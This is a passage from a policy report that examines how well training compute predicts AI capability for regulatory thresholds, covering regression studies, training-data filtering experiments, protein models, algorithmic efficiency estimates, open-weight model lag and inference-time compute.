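so a small developer would need about 61 times as much compute to match a Microsoft model from the same period. The figure for DeepSeek was only 2.3. Models from the same developer and period also differed a lot. Those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times more. On a test of advanced mathematics, the gap was 186-fold. Both are still smaller than the spread in compute itself, which differed by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

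### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' most quoted result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. They calculated this by taking the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and dividing each one's fitted score into its components. Compute's share was 77% for the older model and 88% for the newer one. The result is therefore not an R² for a sample of leading models.

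The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. The increase in compute alone predicted a rise of 2.9. Methods shared across the field added 0.7, and the difference between the developers added 0.3. The remaining −1.3 is there because GPT-4.5 scored much lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its date and size.

This calculation depends on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP, almost 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.5. In the regression, a model whose compute was overestimated looks the same as an inefficient one.

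Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from these outside estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 to a rise in log-odds of about 1.8, as calculated from the two scores. But they appear to have calculated DeepSeek V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, using all 671 billion of its parameters, although only about 37 billion process any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, recommends counting only those active parameters. That gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, and with the same slope compute would contribute only about 0.5.

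Compute probably did drive much of the progress at the frontier, since the leading developers increased it enormously, but the figure of 80% to 90% is much less certain than it looks. It also describes an earlier kind of model, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They had no data on the computation those models use while doing so. When they added the ten excluded models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

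### An informal test of Prentice's fourth criterion

Mertens and colleagues' regression can serve as a rough test of Prentice's fourth criterion, though they did not set out to validate a surrogate. The "treatment" is a model's developer and release period, which together stand for methods, data and staff. If compute met the criterion, the developer and date effects would all be zero, because once a model's compute was known, knowing who made it and when would not improve predictions of its capability.

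Among models trained with the same compute, scores differed by period and developer. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than those from the first (standard error 0.13). Microsoft's models scored 1.41 higher than small developers' models from the same period (standard error 0.09). With an amount of compute that would give a small developer's model a score of 30%, a Microsoft model would score about 64%. The effects for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the criterion fails if even one developer differs.

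This is fairly strong evidence that compute fails the fourth criterion for general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about why, because nobody assigned methods to developers at random. In 2023, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could be a company's main product, built by its best engineers. In 2025, a model with the same compute might be a low-budget side project. Equal compute therefore doesn't make the two models comparable, which is the same problem that led medical statisticians to principal stratification.

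Some of the developer effects may not reflect better methods. If the regression uses too high a compute figure for DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek will look less efficient than it is. A developer whose training data included questions similar to those in MMLU-Pro would look more efficient. Some developers' advantage may also come from learning from stronger "teacher" models, whose training compute is not counted in the total.

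Compute can still be a useful predictor even if it fails the fourth criterion, because prediction requires only the third, that the surrogate is associated with the outcome. Compute clearly meets that criterion for general ability. For a rule about which developers must file reports, how widely capability varies at a given level of compute matters more than whether the developer effects are exactly zero.

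### Do old predictions hold for new models?

A compute threshold should exempt only models that are too weak to be dangerous, so a regulator may care more about the best model at a given level of compute than about the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used data from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each of six benchmarks, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

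To test whether the boundaries lasted, they then divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a boundary to one period and checked it against the next. If the boundary held, 98% of the newer models would also fall below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, too many of the newer models exceeded the boundary at first. The old boundaries also mostly held for about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

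This is better evidence than a correlation, because Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested their predictions on models they had not used to make them. But an error of two points can mean that twice as many new models exceed the boundary as expected (4% instead of 2%), and those are the models a regulator would most want to know about. A flat boundary that ignored compute was off by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for the boundary based on compute. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from setting the boundary so high that few models of any size could exceed it.

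The boundaries also moved much more over several years than from one quarter to the next. In a separate analysis by parameter count, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest models in their data. Part of this gain came from more compute, because developers now train models of that size on far more text, but better training methods also contributed.

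In a side result, they reduced the six benchmarks to three underlying measures, which together captured about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose clearly with compute. How well compute predicts a dangerous skill may therefore depend on how closely that skill follows general ability.

### Why prediction is poor near a legal threshold

Age predicts height very well among people from birth to eighteen, but knowing that one fourteen-year-old is two months older than another helps little in predicting which is taller. Children's growth follows the same pattern in both groups, but fourteen-year-olds differ too little in age for its effect to stand out from the other differences between them.

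The same thing happens with compute. Suppose log-odds rise by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, and that individual models are scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is roughly what Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold spread implies. Then

R² = (0.8² × V) / (0.8² × V + 0.5²)

where V is the variance of log₁₀(compute) among the models. For models spread evenly between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, V is 3 and R² is 0.88. For models spread evenly over a single factor of ten, V is 1/12 and R² is 0.18. The slope and the scatter are the same in both cases.

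If two models fall on either side of the EU's threshold, one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^25, the smaller model would score higher about one time in four on these assumptions. With the flatter slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models, this rises to about one time in three. If the models differed a thousandfold in compute, the smaller one would score higher only about once in 3,000 comparisons. A threshold therefore separates frontier models from small ones very reliably, but it is a poor guide to which models near it are more capable.

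Errors in the compute figures make capability harder to predict. Many companies do not publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones by a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be compatible with anything from about 10^24 to 10^27, a range that includes both the European and the American thresholds.

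Such errors weaken the association only moderately over a wide range of compute, but they can obscure it among models whose compute differs by less than a factor of ten. Even if every estimate were in the "confident" category, with errors as large as the category allows, error would account for about half the variation in estimated compute among those models. The rule for counting parameters can also determine which side of a threshold a model is on. Counting all of DeepSeek V3's parameters puts it at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, while counting only the active ones puts it at about 3 × 10^24, below it.

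Some errors make compute look like a better predictor than it is. When other information is scarce, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of studies of how compute relates to benchmarks, because using the scores to estimate compute would inflate the correlation.

Developers usually know much more about their own compute than outsiders do, so estimation errors are a bigger problem for validating compute as a surrogate for capability than for applying the law. Developers' own figures can still contain errors. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use, and there is no universal agreement on how to measure it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that American and European rules rely on figures that developers report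 themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

Release date also confounds the relationship between training compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, which would mean a 32-fold increase over the two and a half years that Mertens and colleagues studied. Training methods and data improved over the same years, so newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple correlation between compute and capability includes the effects of both.

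Mertens and colleagues could adjust for date because developers released models of many sizes in every period. Their results hardly changed when they adjusted by quarter or with a monthly trend instead of by three long periods. The adjustment is much harder at the frontier, because there are few leading models and a newer one has usually had both more compute and better methods than the one it replaced.

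### Different dangerous knowledge at the same compute

All of these studies measured general ability. Some of the clearest evidence on dangerous capability comes from experiments that changed the training data while keeping training compute nearly constant.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and the others on the same text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A less strict filter passed some of the suspicious documents to a small classifier model. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute.

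The test questions covered facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they also did worse than the unfiltered model, but their scores were not as close to chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably suffer. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text.

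This is a more direct test of the fourth criterion than the regression on 809 models, because O'Brien and colleagues controlled how each model was trained. Filtering the training data changed the outcome but left training compute almost unchanged, so this result also violates causal necessity. However, the outcome was knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to help make them. The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer when given one, so a filtered model with access to a search engine might look up much of what it had never learned.

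Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering training data in terms of compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove their knowledge of medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that such small models would not have anyway. When they blocked individual medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold reduction in compute. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but nobody knows whether that trend continues for models thousands of times larger.

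The Chinese company Moonshot made a similar comparison with a model close to the frontier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The two versions probably used similar amounts of compute.

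Moonshot's filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model was still very good at hacking. One plausible reason is that finding and exploiting software flaws relies on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas much hazardous biology consists of specific facts. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks, but the two models were not trained with the same amount of compute. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the newer model has the same base as K3 but received substantially more reinforcement learning.

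Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but less well at hacking. American and British government testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This is unproven, but if true, it would be another case of training data shaping a dangerous skill separately from general ability.

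### Specialised biological models

Filtering makes a model less dangerous than its compute suggests, so a compute threshold would overestimate the danger. A threshold could also underestimate the danger of specialised biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and need far less compute than chatbots. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the training compute of two older protein models, ESM2-150M and ProtBERT, at about 10^21 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

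ESM3 is a more advanced family of protein models, which can design new proteins with a chosen structure or function. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. But for a model of that size and the 771 billion tokens they mention, the usual formula gives only

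6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

so the higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. If the lower figure is right, the open version used about 1,500 times less compute than the EU's threshold. It would also have fallen below the special threshold of 10^23 for biological models in President Biden's executive order.

Within the ESM3 family, training compute may also be a poor guide to risk. Users can access the two larger versions only through the developer's service, which includes safety filters, but anyone can run the smallest on their own computer. A lower compute threshold might cover the largest model but not the smallest, which is the hardest to control.

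It is much less clear that any of these models is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation, but they call this assessment subjective. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI models can now generate DNA sequences as long as whole genomes, but that no published study has shown a new human pathogen designed by AI working in the laboratory.

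Biological models therefore do not yet prove that a low-compute model can be highly dangerous. But a compute threshold based on chatbots cannot simply be applied to them, because the same amount of compute produces different abilities when a model learns from proteins instead of text. Regulators would need separate evidence of how compute relates to danger in biological models before setting a threshold for them.

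## How fast does algorithmic efficiency weaken the link?

Developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. Mertens and colleagues found some of this effect in their regression, where models from the last period they studied outscored models from the first that were trained with the same compute. A legislated compute threshold is fixed, so the models just below it become more capable every year. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. A threshold keeps most of its value as an indicator of capability for several years at the low end of that range, but loses it within months at the high end.

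### What an efficiency gain is

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of training compute. Researchers measure a gain by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. *Effective compute* is a model's actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference year. With the earlier year as the reference, the newer model's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

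Gains in algorithmic efficiency come from new architectures (the arrangement of a model's parameters), better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), better ways of dividing compute between a larger model and more text, and cleaner training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, argues that data may account for most of the improvement, which would make "algorithmic" a slightly misleading name.

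A better training method can raise capability without changing compute. In Fleming and DeMets's scheme this is pathway 3, in which a treatment bypasses the surrogate. A developer can also save money by using the method to train an equally capable model with less compute. The danger then stays the same while the surrogate falls, which is closer to pathway 2 and matters most under a compute cap. In the notation for comparing many trials, the first case has α_i = 0 and a positive β_i, and the second has a negative α_i and a β_i near zero. Both kinds of point tend to lower the trial-level R².

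### Estimates from existing models

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There are usually too few models for this to work well. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

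The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues, who built the benchmark index described earlier, used

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability on the index and F is its training compute. k is how much capability rises with compute, and b captures everything else, mainly the quality of methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used one recipe at four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for leading models, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of 0.297 in b allows ln(F) to fall by 0.297 / k without any loss of capability, so

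annual gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a gain of 4× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1× to 10×. The Llama 3.1 models give 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but could not find a reason to exclude it.

Their result is higher than the best-known earlier estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that pre-training efficiency improved about 3× a year. A later calculation with updated data gives a range of 1.5× to 64×. The 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, but in fact they differ widely. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

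The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI fitted trend lines to the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by 16× a year on the median line and by about 60× on a weighted average. For the following year, MIRI forecast a fall of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. These figures include improvements made after pre-training, which the 2024 study left out. A regulator who wants to know what models below a compute threshold can do needs this kind of estimate, but it will be too high if developers of small models tune them to the benchmarks.

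Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but it called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Agreement between estimates isn't always reassuring either, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known figures that all imply costs halve every six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

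### Gains that depend on scale

Controlled experiments on small models give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, newer text made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57× a year, well short of the roughly 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports a similar rate, about 1.6× a year, when data and model size stay fixed.

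One explanation for the low figures is that some improvements help small models little but large ones much more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first tested improvements one at a time on a small model, measuring how much each reduced the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most reduced it by less than half. They then trained models of several sizes with two architectures, the Transformer, which almost all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

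Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated, the early Transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better balance between model size and amount of text, which developers adopted in 2022, added a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together added 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

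This comes to about 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two factors depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. For small models, the total gain since 2012 was less than 100-fold.

The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the 352 comes from extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considers this a serious weakness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the scale-dependence as conclusively shown, which seems too strong, but it offers a helpful extreme case:

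capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the quality of the available algorithms, A, improves from 10 to 100. A developer with training compute T = 10 gets a capability of 100 both before and after, because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. A developer with T = 1,000 goes from a capability of 10,000 to 100,000.

If real efficiency gains are at all like this, compute is a better surrogate than the headline rates suggest, since a model trained with 10^20 FLOP will not catch up with much larger models through better algorithms alone. This matters less near the legal thresholds, because a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is large enough to benefit from almost every algorithmic improvement that helps a model just above the EU's threshold.

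Scale-dependence also makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that what looked like a steady flow of new algorithms may have been one older algorithm yielding larger gains as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient.

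### What the rates imply for a threshold

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed at the start / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later. The compute needed falls tenfold in log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^26 FLOP | Time to lose a factor of ten |
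|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^23 | 1 year |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that crosses it today has an effective compute of about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms. A developer could now match the capability of a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below both that threshold and the EU's.

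For models near the thresholds, a rate between 3× and 10× seems most likely. The lower estimates come mostly from very small models or leave out the later stages of training, and the highest ones rely on benchmarks that developers can tune for. But all of these estimates are based on prediction error or general benchmark scores. The compute needed for a dangerous skill that depends on specific training data could fall at a different rate.

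Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their index, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 at a fixed level of compute. By their conversion to METR's time horizon, 0.3 points is a tripling, so the tasks that a model trained with a fixed amount of compute can handle would become about three times as long each year. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so growth could be much slower or faster.

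### More developers reach a capability, but the largest reach it first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences of falling training costs. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. The *performance effect* is that each developer can train a more capable model with the same budget.

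Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and a dangerous capability initially takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and everyone gets the improvements immediately, the largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the second after 3.1 years and the third after 5.2 years. By then the largest developer still has 100 times the effective compute of the third, and may have discovered further dangerous capabilities.

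Cheaper hardware makes the access effect stronger. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. With efficiency gains of 3× a year as well, the cost would fall by a factor of

3^3 × 2^1.5 ≈ 76

in three years, to about $1.3 million. A compute threshold cannot register cheaper chips at all, since the number of operations stays the same.

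The performance effect is the better argument for compute thresholds. If new dangers generally appear first in the models trained with the most compute, watching those models gives early warning. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading developers to stay ahead, partly because they also increase their spending and keep their best methods secret. But the lead shrinks if a task has a *performance ceiling*, beyond which a better model is no more useful. For example, once a model can reliably give all the help someone needs to make a particular weapon, smaller developers can catch up on that task.

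### How far cheaper and open models lag

Most people who use a capable model did not train it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without using any training compute. So the delay before a capability appears in an open-weight model matters as much as the cost of training.

The delay is short for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* finds them 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for.

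In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

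In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

A short lag does not prove that training has become more efficient, since an open-weight model could have used as much compute as a closed one. But several open-weight models used much less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is roughly right, a model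 trained with less than half the EU's compute threshold performed about as well as one trained with five times the American threshold. Some of DeepSeek's gain probably comes from reasoning at length before answering, or from learning from other models' outputs, rather than from more efficient training.

### Can regulators keep up by moving the threshold?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the link weakens gradually and the law can be updated to keep up. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California reviews its definition every year.

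It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would therefore have to rise fivefold a year, while one meant to cover a fixed capability would have to fall threefold a year if efficiency triples each year. If both started at 10^26, after three years they would be 1.25 × 10^28 and 3.7 × 10^24, more than 3,000 times apart. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, which favours raising the threshold, while the American state laws focus on particular harms, which favours lowering it.

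Raising the threshold makes sense if an older capability stops being dangerous once others have moved ahead, which may happen where defenders have better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find flaws first, but they expect biology to favour the attacker. Even in cybersecurity, defenders have to act on what their models find. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then about half a year behind the best models, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

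Regulators need a reliable estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves to lower the threshold by the right amount. Epoch AI's interval is 2× to 50× a year, so the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP could be between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 after one year, and between 8 × 10^20 and 1.3 × 10^25 after three years at a constant rate. Regulators could avoid forecasting by testing the best models at several levels of compute each year and setting the threshold below the lowest level at which a model has the dangerous capability. This is probably the best version of the defence, but it would need good tests of models below the current threshold, and most of their developers have no legal duty to test them.

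Progress may also come in jumps. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain in efficiency over 11 years. They also point out that a method which depends on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so nobody may recognise its importance until a developer trains a large model with it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models matched the effect of about a tenfold increase in compute on some benchmarks. A regulator who reviewed the threshold once a year could miss a jump of that size for months.

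A lower threshold would also lose some of the advantages of using compute. At 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the law would cover more small companies, and as chips became cheaper it would eventually cover universities. Lowering the threshold also would not recover model weights that people had already downloaded.

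## How does inference-time compute change capability?

A better algorithm changes a model before release, but users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. *Inference-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it answers a question or carries out a task. None of the legal thresholds count users' inference-time compute.

The amounts are small next to training. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the model with 400 billion parameters from the first section would use roughly

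2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

to work through 100 million tokens, about one 450,000th of the compute that went into training it. Yet a budget of that size can decide whether a leading model succeeds at a long task.

### Ways to use more computation

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it room to break the problem into steps and correct its mistakes. Another is to have it attempt the problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. Search applies the same idea to parts of a solution. The software generates several possible next steps, scores them and continues only from the most promising, as chess and Go programs do.

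An agent uses tools, looks at the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Several agents can also divide a job between them. Tools can help a model without any further training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. An agent's token budget can also be very large. In one Epoch AI test, models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not.

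### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%. Running the model 100 times would therefore make a success likely with no change to its training compute.

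The formula assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over tasks, and the model succeeds 4% of the time on half of them and never on the rest. A hundred attempts would then solve about 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall.

A user with 100 answers also needs a reliable way to check which ones are right. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers are right, the check accepts those 20 and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right.

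The assumptions that answers are independent and questions are equally hard fit poorly with the results of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions from many fields, the reported gains imply that a model's first answer was right about 24% of the time. Under those assumptions, ten answers would include a right one about 94% of the time. When the researchers divided a fixed budget into ten separate runs, at least one run succeeded on only 61% of the questions, even though the models could answer several times in each run.

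The models also tended to stop producing new answers. On four of the five benchmarks where models worked without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. The 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

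### How much training can it replace?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes an early rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They expected each technique to reduce the training compute needed by about a factor of ten while increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For AlphaCode, a programming model, generating about 30 times as many samples could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Where solutions are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, they thought a million times more inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute, but they expected few tasks to meet these conditions.

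Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which draws partly on the same work, reports that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute.

Newer data give roughly similar results. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, although the article gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The increase in operations may be smaller still, because smaller models use fewer operations per token.

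Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied. If so, more inference compute can make up for only a limited amount of missing training. The evidence for this limit is weaker than it looks, because most of the points on those curves come from different models that used different numbers of tokens. A flat curve therefore need not mean that any one model had stopped improving. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts.

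McFadyen and colleagues tested the same models at different budgets, which avoids the first problem. They compared the budgets that evaluators typically allow with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
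| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

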